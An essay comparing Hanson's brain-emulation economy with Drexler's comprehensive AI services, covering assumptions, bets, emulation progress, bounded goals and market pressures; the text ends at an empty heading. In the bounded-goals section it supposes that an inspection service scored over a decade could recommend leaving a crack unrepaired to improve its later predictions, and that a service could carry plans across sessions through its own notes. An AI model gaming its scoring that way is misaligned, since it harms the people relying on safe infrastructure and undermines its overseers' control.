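# Economies of brain emulations and economies of AI services: work, wages, control and risk

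## The two forecasts and what they assume

Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) and Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) are book-length forecasts of an economy in which machines do most of the work. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, expects the machines to be copies of people. In his forecast, engineers scan a human brain, run a working model of it on a computer, and make as many copies as employers will pay for. Drexler, an engineer known for his writing on nanotechnology, expects AI to take over work one task at a time until it covers every task that people do. Software for translation and image recognition had already begun to take over such tasks when he wrote. Hanson and Drexler knew each other's work, but neither wrote a full comparison.

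Hanson uses "em", short for brain emulation, to mean a computer model of a particular human brain, close enough to think and work as that person would. In an emulation economy, ems do most of the work. Drexler writes instead about AI services. A service is a capability that a system delivers as a task with limited scope, time and resources, such as translating a document or testing a piece of software. If services together cover all tasks, including developing new services, Drexler calls them comprehensive AI services, or CAIS.

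An agent is a system that chooses actions over time in pursuit of a goal. The goal may be bounded, like driving a passenger to the airport, or open-ended, like making a company as rich as possible. Drexler accepts agents as one kind of product that AI developers can supply, but he thinks nobody needs an AGI (artificial general intelligence) agent, a single general-purpose system that pursues open-ended goals of its own.

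### Hanson's method: assume cheap ems, then apply the textbooks

Hanson came to economics from physics and philosophy, and George Mason University's *Robin D. Hanson* also lists nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. He published the book in June 2016 and a longer revised edition in June 2018. He wanted to refute the common view that nobody can foresee the social effects of a disruptive technology, and to show how much he could say about the em scenario. The book's topics range from the cooling pipes of em cities to em marriages. The economist Bryan Caplan complained on Econlib (2016) that it barely discusses the lives of biological human beings. Hanson replied, in a passage Caplan quotes, that very little happens to those humans during the em era, so a book that gave them equal emphasis would be very short.

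He assumes that emulations are cheap to make, then repeatedly applies what physicists, economists and other scientists already agree on and combines the results into one consistent picture. Where the science doesn't settle a value, he picks the most likely one, or a simple one that lets him continue the analysis. His assumption of competitive markets with little regulation is one such choice.

Hanson expects employers to create ems for any job that yields a few times the cost of the hardware. He concedes that governments could prevent this if they coordinated globally to regulate copying, but says this would require strong surveillance, which is hard to manage. A reader who thinks governments would manage it has reason to doubt much of the book, regardless of progress in neuroscience.

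Hanson adds four technical assumptions:

- Engineers can emulate a brain and copy the result. Each copy starts with exactly the memories and habits of the original, and its experience diverges from there.
- Ems can run at different speeds. A kilo-em runs at 1,000 times human speed and a milli-em at a thousandth of it. The hardware cost is roughly proportional to speed, probably across a range from a millionth of human speed to a million times it.
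- Nobody can usefully reorganise an em, beyond a limited set of tweaks, because brains are complex and scientists understand them poorly.
- When ems arrive, other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human-level ability. Hanson infers this from the field's past rate of progress.

Hanson's assumption that ems are not reorganised keeps them human, so he can apply to them what social scientists have learned about people. His assumption about other AI leaves jobs for ems. If conventional software could already perform most jobs, employers would have little reason to rent an em, and the "substantial era" of high demand for em labour that Hanson describes might never begin.

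In an interview titled *When Simulations Replace Reality*, the science writer John Horgan asked Hanson how engineers could emulate a brain when scientists cannot explain brains. Hanson replied that engineers need to understand only how each type of cell processes signals, and that they can copy the higher levels of organisation without knowing why they work.

### Drexler's method: follow how developers make and sell AI

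Drexler's 2019 report, published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was a reply to earlier thinking about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Researchers had typically imagined a superintelligence as a rational agent that chooses whatever actions best serve its goals, an abstraction that began as an idealised model of human decision makers. Drexler considered the AI systems of his day "quite unlike minds". He proposed to ask how people produce such systems, what the systems do, and what they will make possible.

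Drexler's extrapolation starts from the tasks that customers value AI for performing. The research and development that produces AI also consists of tasks, such as interpreting a client's request, suggesting a design, building and testing the system, monitoring it in use, and upgrading it. AI can gradually take over these tasks too, and better tools then speed up the making of still better tools. Drexler calls this improvement recursive because the products feed back into the process that makes them. It happens across many tools and development teams, without any single system having to rewrite itself.

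If the process continues long enough, the services cover every task, including the development of new services. General intelligence is then a property of the whole system of services. If a customer wants something that no existing service can do, the development services produce one that can. Drexler accepts that self-modifying AGI agents would become easier to build over this period, but he expects them to lose their usefulness, because superhuman capabilities would already be available as services by the time anyone could build such an agent.

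Drexler's forecast requires much less new technology than Hanson's. It needs machine learning to keep improving but doesn't need brain scanners. It also assumes that companies will keep selling AI as separate products, each with a clear task, even as AI grows much stronger. His critics attacked this assumption.

Section 4 of Drexler's report describes how developers already worked in 2019 and how that way of working could scale up to superintelligent services. It also recommends that developers adhere to this services model, arguing that doing so would help with safety and would be natural and practical anyway. If developers find that one broad agent earns more than a hundred narrow services, Drexler's description would be wrong, but his advice might still be good, and perhaps more urgent. *The Age of Em* is mainly a prediction, so evidence about what developers do is simpler to apply to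 it.

### What they wrote about each other

Hanson was a research associate of the institute that published Drexler's report. Drexler cites Hanson's ems in section 29.6 of the report as an example of computational persons.

Hanson reviewed the report in a February 2019 blog post titled *How Lumpy AI Services?*, in which he sided with Drexler and did not mention ems. He had long argued that innovation rarely comes in large lumps, so one small AI project is unlikely to leap ahead of the rest of the world. He found a similar argument about tasks in the report, which holds that powerful AI is safer when it comes as many specific services, often from separate firms. Hanson traced the idea to 1988, when Drexler and the computer scientist Mark Miller imagined software as a market of small modules with their own resources and property rights. He accused Drexler's critics of ignoring what economists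 know about the size of firms.

That silence is odd, because the two men start from much the same view of intelligence. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson describes the key to intelligence as having many tools, none of them fully general, which also fits Drexler's view. They disagree about what it would take to assemble the tools. Hanson thinks that a human mind contains a huge number of them, finely adapted to one another and to the economy around them, and that inventing substitutes from scratch would cost far more than copying them all. Drexler thinks that developers can build the tools separately and automate more and more of that work. Hanson's view makes ems more likely than ordinary AI to be the first machines to match people, while Drexler's view makes ordinary AI more likely.

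### The bets on which would come first

Hanson made an even-odds bet on ems with Joshua Fox and published the full terms. The bet settles when non-biological general intelligence, at human level or higher, first routinely controls more computing power than ordinary biological humans do. Computing power is measured in gate operations per second, with human brains converted to an equivalent number. If ems or systems derived from them control most of the non-biological share of computing power at that moment, Fox pays Hanson the current value of $3,000 invested in a fund like the S&P 500 on the day of the bet. If other AI controls most of it, Hanson pays Fox the same sum. They agreed to decide doubtful cases by whether the outcome is closer to an emulation of the specific cell connections in a particular human brain or to general algorithms of the kind that appear in AI journals. The bet is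 void if the terms no longer make sense by then.

Hanson argues by analogy with bacteria, cities, languages and legal codes, which have accumulated so much detailed adaptation that it makes little sense to redesign them from scratch. He regards the human mind as one of the most intricately adapted systems we know, and points out that the world economy has adapted to human minds. A new kind of mind that inherits all this detail should therefore have a strong competitive advantage over one that has to reinvent it.

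Hanson has another bet, with the forecaster Matthew Barnett, on whether ems will come before "de novo" AGI, meaning AGI that developers build without copying a brain. Barnett posted the question *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett* on the forecasting site Metaculus. By October 2024, 71 people had made predictions, which together gave Hanson a 3% chance of winning. The same page lists a further wager, that OpenAI's GPT language models would bring in less than $1 billion from customers before 2025, and forecasters gave Hanson a 1% chance of winning it. In late 2025, a separate Metaculus question, posted by the user will_aldred (2024), showed a 1% forecast that mind uploading would precede AGI.

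Events have so far supported the forecasters. Developers built capable AI by training it on text and other data, without emulation, and no system on the market reproduces a particular person's brain. The bet with Fox is still unsettled, because AI can do a large share of the world's work before it controls more computing power than some eight billion human brains. But for Hanson to win, ems would have to appear before then and overtake everything else.

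Two of the technical assumptions in *The Age of Em* hold up well for today's AI systems, because operators can copy them and run them at different speeds. The assumption that ems can't be reorganised does not carry over to these systems, since developers retrain and modify them all the time. The assumption that other AI would be less than halfway to human level when ems arrive now looks untenable. Hanson's reasoning about how competition affects workers whom employers can copy may therefore still apply to other kinds of AI. His reasoning from human psychology, about how ems would love, age and trust their own copies, applies much less well.

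Hanson has not shortened his timetable. His book put the next economic era about a century away. In a later post, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expects a transition "sometime in the next few centuries" if past trends continue. The transition would take roughly a decade, and afterwards the economy might double every few months or faster, compared with about every fifteen years today.

### How far brain emulation has got

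Emulation has made real progress since 2016, from a very low base. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it. They also distinguish emulation from simulation, which helps in judging claims about digital people. A simulation matches what a system does, while an emulation does so by reproducing the internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. In their example, a language model trained on a person's diary may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

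To make an em, engineers would need a scan, models of the cells and a fast enough computer. The scan is a long way off. Researchers have complete wiring maps, or connectomes, only for small animals such as a worm with about 300 neurons and the fruit fly with about 140,000. Google and its partners published the largest, which covers the central nervous system of a male fruit fly, in September 2026 (Google Research, *A connectomics milestone*, 2026). *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli and colleagues, web edition) reports that the largest volume of human brain mapped down to the synapse is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain.

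The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, so even at the zebrafish price a full map would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. Most of the expense is in checking the automated tracing. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million to image and another $7–21 billion for humans to proofread. AI is already reducing the labour of reconstruction, so this obstacle may shrink faster than the others.

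The cell models are the harder scientific problem, and Hanson told Horgan that engineers would need them. A connectome shows which neurons connect, but not how strong each connection is or how readily each cell fires, and synapses that look alike can behave differently. In *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026) propose training a machine-learning system to infer these properties from detailed images. To train it, researchers would have to stimulate the cells in a piece of tissue, record their responses, and then image the same piece in molecular detail. No standard datasets of this kind exist. The team thinks it feasible to collect them and suggests the retina as an early test, because researchers can control the light that goes in and record the signals that come out. Kording and colleagues write that if the method fails there,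 the programme fails. Hanson may well be right that engineers can copy a brain without a theory of thought, but his argument depends on cell-by-cell knowledge that nobody yet has.

Computers are the closest of the three to being ready. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale model would need one to three petabytes of memory and about 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second. Large computing clusters have already run simulations approaching that scale, though with greatly simplified neurons.

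People can easily mistake partial progress towards brain emulation for a complete emulation. In March 2026, the start-up Eon Systems released a widely shared video of a virtual fly that walks, grooms itself and eats, and its chief executive announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a more modest achievement. The team joined an existing model of the fly's brain to an existing model of its body. Every 15 milliseconds, signals from the virtual world activate sensory neurons in the brain model, and a few output neurons then steer the body. The neurons are simplified, learning is largely missing, and the team chose the links between brain and body partly by hand.

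A critic went further in *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*. The body model already contains controllers for walking and grooming, so a short script (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed; otherwise walk) could replace the brain and produce much the same video. This objection seems decisive against the word "upload", but it leaves open whether the brain model does anything meaningful, which the video cannot show either way. In a living fly, some 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn the brain's commands into leg movements, and Eon's fly had none of them. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (October 2026) extends this line of work to the nerve cord.

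Neuroscientists' targets for mammals are much further out. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) treats a coarse model of the mouse brain as feasible within five years and sets a twenty-year horizon for a functional digital twin of the human brain. Stanford plans to build such a human twin and train it on five years of new data, though The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes open questions about its usefulness and feasibility. A twin that only predicts brain activity would be a simulation, not an em, because an em has to be a particular person who can do a job. If the twenty-year horizon is about right, the first em would enter the job market in the late 2040s and compete with ordinary AI that had improved for two more decades.

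## Whole workers or separate tasks as the unit of production

In the emulation economy, an employer rents a worker, while in Drexler's economy a customer orders a task. The software that performs the task can start when the order arrives and stop when the result is ready. Many of the other differences between the two forecasts stem from this one, because a worker, unlike a task, has a past and wishes.

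### From a scan to a job

If a construction firm in the emulation economy needs a structural engineer, someone must first have scanned a suitable person. Hanson expects the earliest scans to destroy the brain. He expects scanners to start with people at the peak of their careers, presumably because early employers want skills they can use at once, and later to prefer young people, who learn better.

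The em, who has the scanned person's memories and habits, then trains for the job. The employer pays for this training only once, since every later copy inherits it. Hanson expects ems to bargain over work through clans, each made up of all the copies descended from one scanned human, so the firm may negotiate with a clan. A clan can win a firm's trust through its reputation or by buying a stake in the firm.

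The law would determine whether an em has a say in being copied. Hanson considers many possible legal regimes and notes that ems who can veto new copies of themselves would feel more strongly that their existence is their own. Slavery is possible, but he thinks it would bring owners little extra profit, since free ems would work for close to the cost of their hardware.

Most ems work in teams, and employers usually copy a whole team together. For common jobs, Hanson expects team members to begin together, socialise mainly with one another, almost never split up, and end or retire together. In rarer specialities, colleagues coordinate less on when each starts and stops. He expects employers to choose members who are similar in age and other social traits but think differently and draw on different information. Even when an employer orders a thousand identical teams, the members of each still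 have to get along, and each team soon develops its own culture.

Most of these workers are spurs, copies made for a short task and then ended or retired. Others have careers that last until their minds grow too inflexible to compete with younger ems, which Hanson thinks happens within a few subjective centuries.

### Why the employer takes the whole mind

A construction firm that employs an emulated engineer wants only her engineering skill, but it also pays for the hardware that runs her childhood memories and her wish to find a partner. This gives it a reason to remove the parts of the emulation that the job doesn't need.

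A commenter on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, argued that a corporation could easily experiment on ems, and that if it could remove half of an em's brain without reducing the em's output by more than half, it would do so as fast as it could. Human brains are similar enough that some cuts might carry over from one em to the next. The reply compared brains to old software. Programmers can change any bit of it, but they struggle to work out which changes would be useful.

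Engineers who had copied a brain cell by cell would be in the same position, because to extract a single skill they would have to know which parts of the brain contribute to it. Designing a bridge takes spatial imagination, but also patience and a sense of what the client meant. An employer who removed the parts of the brain that support those abilities might not discover the mistake until a project went wrong.

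In a 2016 mailing-list exchange, *Critical take on The Age of Em*, a contributor arguing Hanson's side took the software analogy further. The contributor pointed out that nobody knows whether brains are more modular than ordinary programs, or whether they rest on a few principles rather than masses of detail. The contributor also said that refactoring, in which programmers try to rejuvenate old programs by reorganising the code without changing its behaviour, is very hard and has had only limited success.

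The analogy is good evidence that redesigning a brain would be expensive, but weaker evidence against pruning one, since programmers often switch off features of systems they could never rewrite. An em firm could also copy a worker a thousand times, try a different cut on each copy, and discard the failures. Hanson allows for some of this. His analysis of wages supposes about 1,000 useful tweaks, and he thinks some ems may have particular brain regions enlarged or reduced. He thinks ems will probably lose some of their inclination towards art, sex or parenting, but probably won't completely lose any major human capacity. He expects the longest-lasting features to be those that support social life, embody shared standards, or are shared by humans and most other mammals.

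The employer therefore has to manage wishes it cannot delete. Hanson expects ems to agree to spend some time in simulations they cannot tell from reality. An em who faces an unusual situation, such as a chance to steal from the firm, will then suspect a test and behave especially loyally. A firm that could edit out the temptation would have much less need for such tests.

### From a request to a result

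In the services economy, the client may be a person or another program. Drexler's main example is translation. A customer submits a French contract to be translated into English. The request specifies the task, and software matches it to a system that can do the translation. The system takes one string and produces another, which Drexler writes as a function, T :: string → string. The task ends when the English text is complete, and the next customer's document starts a new one.

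Translation is a narrow task, but the breadth of knowledge it can draw on has no fixed limit. Knowing some chemistry helps in translating chemistry textbooks, and knowing some psychology helps in translating novels. Google's translation software was already moving toward this breadth when Drexler wrote. One of its neural networks learned to translate in both directions for 12 pairs of languages. It used 278 million parameters (adjustable numbers), no more than a network for a single pair, and performed reasonably close to the best single-pair systems. Sentences with the same meaning clustered together inside the network whatever their language, which suggests that it represented meaning partly independently of language. The training examples, scoring and limits on computing power defined the task implicitly, so nobody had to write a formal definition of translation.

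Drexler also separates developing a service from delivering it. A translation system does not need to be able to build translation systems. A development service can use enormous computing power to train a system, then test it and release a fixed version that needs little computing power to run. Developers can then pool data from many deployed copies and use it to build the next version. Development is also a service, so the services that build others must themselves be built, a regress Drexler calls "loopy, not infinite".

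A single animal has to stay alive between tasks, learn from its own experience, and have a wide range of general skills. Drexler lists continuous existence and self-modification among the traits that evolution required but engineers can leave out. A brain emulation inherits the whole combination, although its owner can at least pause it.

His explanation of why services would stay on task has held up less well. He argued that when developers optimise a system for both quality and efficiency, it will lose every ability the task does not need, much as the design of a racing car leaves no room for passengers. He wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path, but many people now get their translations from general language models that can also plan a route. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay written more than four years after the report, makes the related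 criticism that Drexler neglected foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses, and left readers picturing a separate model trained from scratch for each task.

This criticism weakens the idea of specialised systems more than the idea of AI services. A customer can still order a translation and receive only a translation, whatever else the underlying model could do. But the customer can no longer assume that the system lacks other abilities, so the limits on what it does have to come from how the provider trains and runs it.

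### How separate tasks add up to general ability

Drexler argues more broadly from the division of labour, which Adam Smith illustrated with pin-making. A modern chemical company needs people who understand organic chemistry, finance, mechanical engineering and customer relations. These specialists can train in parallel, because an engineer rarely needs to know what an accountant knows. Merging their daily work would bring little benefit, and their coordinator needs only part of each specialist's knowledge. Drexler concludes that one giant system doing the whole company's work would have to reproduce these divisions internally, where they would be harder to see.

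He supports this with another Google translation network, in which a managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few "experts" chosen from thousands of small networks. The experts started with the same structure but came to specialise in different features of grammar and meaning during training, without anyone assigning them those roles. This is good evidence that labour tends to divide, but poor evidence that it divides into separate products, because Google trained all the experts together as a single system. Whether unified systems would outcompete collections of services depends on costs that the example doesn't measure.

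The emulation economy also divides labour, and Hanson expects its firms to define jobs more narrowly than firms do today. But it divides the work between people, so even an em who only checks welds has a whole mind. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson described Drexler's claim as one about the lumpiness of tasks, and Hanson's ems are very lumpy by that standard.

Drexler explains how narrow services could together cover every task by imagining a space in which each point is a task and similar tasks lie close together. The space has many dimensions because tasks differ in subject matter, the kind of output required, how quickly the customer needs it, and other ways. Each service covers a region of the space, like a tile on a floor. Broader services are larger tiles, and gaps between tiles are tasks that no existing service performs.

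Drexler thinks engineers could build this picture as well as imagine it. Machine-learning systems already represent images, sentences and products as long lists of numbers, or vectors, arranged so that similar things have similar vectors. Engineers could train a system to place requests and services in the same space. If a request has the vector q and a service has the vector k, a common measure of how well they match is cosine similarity:

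(q · k) / (|q| |k|)

The value is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The system would send each request to the services with the highest scores. Drexler cites a search method that finds 100 close neighbours among more than ten million vectors within milliseconds on one processor. The Chinese retailer Alibaba used the method to match products to customers on a scale of billions.

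When no existing service can handle a request, a second layer of services trains a new system for it. The first customer for such a task waits longer, and someone has to pay for the data and computing power. A third layer behind this one carries out full AI research and development, and is broader, slower and more expensive still.

Drexler says that the tiles would remain a useful way of thinking even if engineers found a better method of matching. His examples show that software can match a well-described request to a suitable product, but not how a large, vague job becomes a set of such requests.

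### Designing a bridge in both economies

Suppose a county wants a road bridge over a river that sometimes floods. Neither author uses this example, but together they give enough detail to work through it.

In the emulation economy, the county hires a firm, which copies a team that has designed bridges before. The members work in a virtual office and already know one another. If they run as kilo-ems, a subjective year of design takes just under nine hours. An official who spends an hour answering a question would keep them waiting for about six subjective weeks, so the firm would probably slow the team down or pause it. The manager runs faster than the others to supervise more of them. The structural engineer makes a spur to check the load calculations, and receives its answer but not its memories. One member remembers a bridge whose foundations washed away, and persuades the rest to move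 a pier. When the design is finished, the firm can end the team, let it retire, or keep it for another bridge.

Drexler describes how an automated design system could work in the services economy. A conversational service discusses the bridge with the county's officials, using sketches and earlier designs, and writes an informal description. A second service turns the description into technical specifications, such as the span, the loads and the flood level, and checks with the officials when something is unclear. The core of the system then generates candidate designs, simulates them, and scores them against the specifications. Useful designs go into a shared library. Other services screen the candidates and compare them with competing proposals, and the officials choose. Drexler notes that human engineers organise their work in much the same way. He expects real systems to divide the work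 more finely, since the methods of structural engineering have little in common with those of chip design.

The em team's knowledge of floods is in its members' minds, so the firm can use it only by running them. In the services version, the knowledge is in the library and in a model of what people care about, which flags important considerations the officials forgot to mention. The system that generates designs doesn't have to remember the last river project. Drexler compares such a system to a human expert who has taken a drug that blocks new long-term memories. The expert could still solve hard problems, and an observer would still call them intelligent.

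The county wants a safe bridge at a reasonable price. The em engineer adopts that goal as part of her job, alongside her own goals, such as a good reputation or a long retirement. The design service works towards a high score on the specifications, which leaves the officials to notice if the specifications fail to express the county's goal.

The work also ends differently. A design service stops when it has delivered the drawings, and the county owes it nothing, but the end of the project affects the lives of the em team's members. Hanson argues that ems would regard the end of a short-lived copy, or spur, as forgetting a few hours rather than as death. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* quotes him as saying that deleting a copy made a few hours ago would usually seem a fairly small loss, while erasing every copy of a trained em might be a great one. The reviewer responded,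 "Really?" That doubt seems fair, because Hanson's argument relies on ems learning to see their copies this way. If they didn't, an employer would have trouble persuading them to make spurs.

The em team's clearest advantage is in combining the parts of a job. The engineer who understands the steel also understands the official's worry about floods, and can account for both without anyone designing an interface between them. Most of the remaining coordination comes from the manager and the team's shared history. In the services economy, someone has to divide the job, pass results between systems, and notice when parts that are good separately don't work well together. Drexler treats this coordination as another service, working alongside human oversight.

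In Bayesian Investor's *Drexler on AI Risk* (2019), the blogger Peter McCluskey tried to picture how this would work for a harder job, curing cancer. As he reads Drexler, people would divide the goal into narrower ones, with a lot of help from AI, and check that each was compatible with human welfare. He guessed that the checking would delay a cure by hours to months, compared with handing the whole problem to a single agent. He thought most people would accept that delay, but he found it hard to model clearly how the services would handle the job. Building a bridge is easier to model because engineers already know how to divide the work.

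### Bounded and open-ended goals

Ems are agents, but so are some of Drexler's services. A self-driving car is an agent, and Drexler counts driving as a service. He also says that even agents with general abilities would be useful within his model. It is therefore wrong to contrast services with ems by calling services "non-agentic", though readers could get that idea from his mention of "non-agent-like" subtasks in engineering design.

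The better contrast is between bounded and open-ended goals. A bounded goal has limits on its scope, the time it covers, and the resources a system may use to pursue it. Without those limits, a goal is open-ended and there is always more to do.

Whether a system is a whole worker or performs separate tasks affects what else it has reason to do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, including survival and more resources. Drexler replies that this holds for goals about the longer-term future. But a system whose only goal is to translate one sentence gains nothing by surviving after it finishes, however intelligent it is.

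Drexler also denies that human-like skills bring human-like goals with them. By 2019, researchers had trained agents to explore out of a kind of "curiosity" and to plan by imagining what might happen next. He argues that life goals don't emerge directly from such learning, even if an agent learns an unlimited number of bounded tasks. An em has life goals because the scan copies them along with the skills. Even a spur, a copy made for a short task such as an hour of checking load calculations, has all the ambitions and loyalties of the engineer it was copied from.

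Drexler writes that no sharp line divides safe services from unsafe AGI agents, or agents from systems that are not agents. He also warns that services working together could develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended.

McCluskey wrote that once a service has memory, it becomes complicated to say whether its goal is narrow. The goal is clearly narrow when software waits for a command, produces a result, and returns to its previous state, and clearly broad when a general-purpose agent is designed to maximise a company's share price. But some narrow software needs to remember things, so it does not return to its previous state.

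A service that inspects the finished bridge every month does much better with memory, because it can compare a crack with last month's measurement instead of relying only on current sensor readings. If its developers score each report separately, the stored measurements are just another input, and the goal still looks narrow. If they instead score the service on the total accuracy of its reports over ten years, the monthly task looks the same, but the goal now extends over a decade. The service might then score better by recommending that the county leave a crack unrepaired, because watching the crack grow would improve its later predictions.

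Separate scoring doesn't remove the problem completely. A service that writes notes for its own later use can record a plan in one session and act on it in the next, even if each session is short. McCluskey was unsure how to classify Siri and Alexa, the voice assistants from Apple and Amazon, for a similar reason. Their designers have some incentive to give them long-term goals so that they learn more about each customer's desires. He could imagine such assistants either fitting Drexler's model or acting much like agents. The question matters more now that many language-model assistants keep notes about their users between conversations.

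Drexler's remedy is to keep memory under outside control. Computers store information separately from the processes that use it, so a provider can run a fresh copy of a fixed system for each task, give it only the information the task requires, and decide what to save afterwards. This works well for translation but is harder to apply to a bridge inspector or a personal assistant, because customers value those services partly for what they remember. McCluskey was more optimistic than Drexler about drawing the distinction, and expected machine-learning developers to agree on how to classify the cases that matter. He called this a strong intuition, and was dissatisfied with the available descriptions of the distinction. Any workable distinction would probably have to cover the memory and the scoring as well as the model, since the same model can serve a narrow or a broad goal depending on how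 it is set up.

An em's employer has much cruder control over what the em knows. Hanson expects ems to be able to afford to save a copy of themselves at least every five subjective minutes, so a firm could go back to a copy of the engineer saved before she learned something inconvenient. But that copy would also lack everything useful she had learned since.

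## Would competition break up workers or merge services?

Hanson and Drexler both describe competitive markets, where anyone who finds a cheaper arrangement can undercut the rest. An employer might do better with only part of an em, or a developer might do better by replacing a hundred services with one system. If either change were profitable enough, the economy would no longer resemble the one Hanson or Drexler forecast.

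### Ems that buy in their own thinking

Twelve years before Hanson published his book, Bostrom (2004) described in *The Future of Human Evolution* how emulated minds might be split into parts. In his scenario, people upload their minds and make many copies, while researchers gradually learn to isolate individual abilities and connect them to parts of other minds. These parts, or modules, may need training before they can communicate. A module that follows a common standard can work with more partners and therefore earns more, so the market encourages standardisation. Some modules might specialise in translating between rival standards.

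An upload can then do her own accounts or buy time from a firm that Bostrom calls Arithmetic-Modules Inc. She can also hire a language module to put her thoughts into words, and eventually an executive module that scans her goals and manages her assets. Each purchase makes her more efficient, so over time uploads who buy these services outcompete those who insist on doing everything themselves. Bostrom points out that the numbers of the self-reliant uploads need not fall, even as their share of the world's population and wealth keeps shrinking. But he also considers a version in which only modules remain, none of them conscious, and calls the result an "uninhabited society".

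Bostrom's imaginary company Arithmetic-Modules Inc. sells a bounded task to anyone who orders it, which is what Drexler means by a service. If Bostrom's scenario came true, Hanson's economy would come to resemble Drexler's, with pieces of human minds doing the work that Drexler expects machine learning to do.

Bostrom presents this as a possibility and gives the main reason for doubting it himself. A maths module might have to be tailored to the language module, and both to the executive module. Standardising modules might then be almost unworkable, and the most efficient bundle of abilities could be about the size of a human mind. He isn't confident of that, because the human bundle evolved under limits that uploads would escape. Evolution could not copy a module from one skull to another or connect two brains at high bandwidth. Ten years later he still took the possibility seriously. *Superintelligence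 18*, an online reading group's summary of part of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, includes the suggestion that artificial minds may outsource so much of their thinking that they become less and less distinct as individuals.

Hanson rules this out by assuming that nobody can usefully reorganise an em beyond a limited set of tweaks. Peter McCluskey, reviewing Hanson's book in 2016, thought its most uncertain assumptions were those about how hard human-level intelligence is to understand. Tom West, a commenter on Econlib, could not imagine engineers emulating a whole brain without coming to understand its components far better than anyone does now, especially with an endless supply of minds to experiment on. He suggested that they would keep the intellect and remove the self-awareness. Hanson answered that nobody knows of a "self-awareness" part that engineers could cut out while leaving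 the rest working.

### Narrower workers without surgery

Employers could get workers with fewer distractions by choosing whom to emulate, without taking minds apart. Caplan noted on Econlib that Hanson's ems descend from a tiny, hand-picked sample of people, and asked why employers wouldn't pick the most "robot-like" ones, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. If they did, he argued, the outcome would be roughly the opposite of most of what Hanson infers from ordinary human behaviour.

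Selecting docile workaholics requires no neuroscience, so Hanson can't answer Caplan by saying that brains are hard to redesign. But a docile workaholic is still a whole person with her own memories and goals, and her employer has to run the whole emulation.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, was more worried about the tweaks. In *Book Review* (2016), he quotes Hanson's suggestion that ems might suppress their sexuality, with an effect like castration that could perhaps be switched on and off. Alexander remarks that he could already do this with enough of the antidepressant Paxil. Simulated drugs would be much more precise than real ones. Researchers could apply them to one small region of the brain, ignore side effects on the body, and test them on copies.

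Two of the possible tweaks trouble him most. One is a stimulant that keeps an em's attention on the job, with a higher dose if the em starts wondering about philosophy. The other lets the boss switch the em's reward centre on and off. An employer who used both could have workers who never think, or want to think, about anything except the current task.

Alexander sees almost no interesting difference between an economy full of heavily tweaked ems and what he calls an Ascended Economy, an idea he draws from the writer Nick Land. He imagines a battery company that replaces its workers with robots, its inventor with an algorithm, and its chief executive with a superintelligent program. Banks replace its human shareholders, and its customers are other companies of the same kind. Every step raises profits, but by the end the company does nothing for anybody.

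Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* that this underrates the usefulness of ordinary human behaviour. The parts of the mind exist because they helped our ancestors compete, so it makes more sense to repair and repurpose them than to throw them out. People who take breaks get more done, and the gain doesn't seem to depend much on their motivation. A wandering mind finds hidden problems and opportunities. Workers who attend only to the immediate task often lose out to colleagues who play office politics and build relationships, which love and sex can help with. Hanson added that an em economy would copy people like Alexander, who wrote long essays on top of a demanding full-time job, with little change.

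Hanson's evidence comes from people who have to work through a whole day, every day. An employer of ems could instead replace a tired worker with a rested copy. Hanson's book, as quoted in Alexander's review, estimates that mental fatigue reduces performance by about 0.1% a minute and that rest restores about 1% a minute, so people need to spend roughly a tenth of the working day on breaks. In one of Alexander's examples, an em surgeon sleeps well once and the hospital saves a copy. Whenever the working surgeon gets tired, the hospital ends that copy after the current operation and starts a new one from the saved copy. In another example, one em takes a holiday every day while a thousand copies, who remember a life of leisure, do the work, so about 99.9% of these ems are working at any moment.

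These tricks support Hanson's view that minds will stay whole, since an employer who can avoid fatigue by copying has less reason to edit it out. But they count against his view that workers will still take breaks. They also suit only jobs in which little carries over from one day to the next. As Hanson told another commenter on Econlib, workers in many jobs learn useful things over time about customers, tools and suppliers, and an employer who keeps going back to a rested copy loses that knowledge.

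The incentive to find better tweaks would be very large. A commenter under *Alexander on Age of Em* imagined researchers who get an em to do the same work with 10% less processing power and charge 5% of the em's wages for the improvement. Suppose an ordinary em costs $1,000 a year to run and earns about the same. The improved em costs $900 plus a royalty of about $50, so employers switch. If a billion ems do that kind of work, the researchers collect about $50 billion a year until someone finds a better tweak. They would probably find volunteers to experiment on. One participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 18* expected that in a low-wage economy, some people facing starvation would agree to extensive experiments on their minds in return for minimal assurances.

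How long minds stay whole therefore matters as much as whether they do. According to Alexander's review, Hanson expects the em era to last only a year or two of calendar time, which fast ems would experience as thousands of years. Some of those ems would be neuroscientists. The limit on tweaks would have to hold through thousands of subjective years of research on people whom the researchers can copy, alter and restore. Hanson offers no long-term assurances, and says only that he can't see thoughtless workers being the most productive in the early em era. His expectation seems reasonable for the first few subjective decades but doubtful for the last few centuries.

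### The case for one large system

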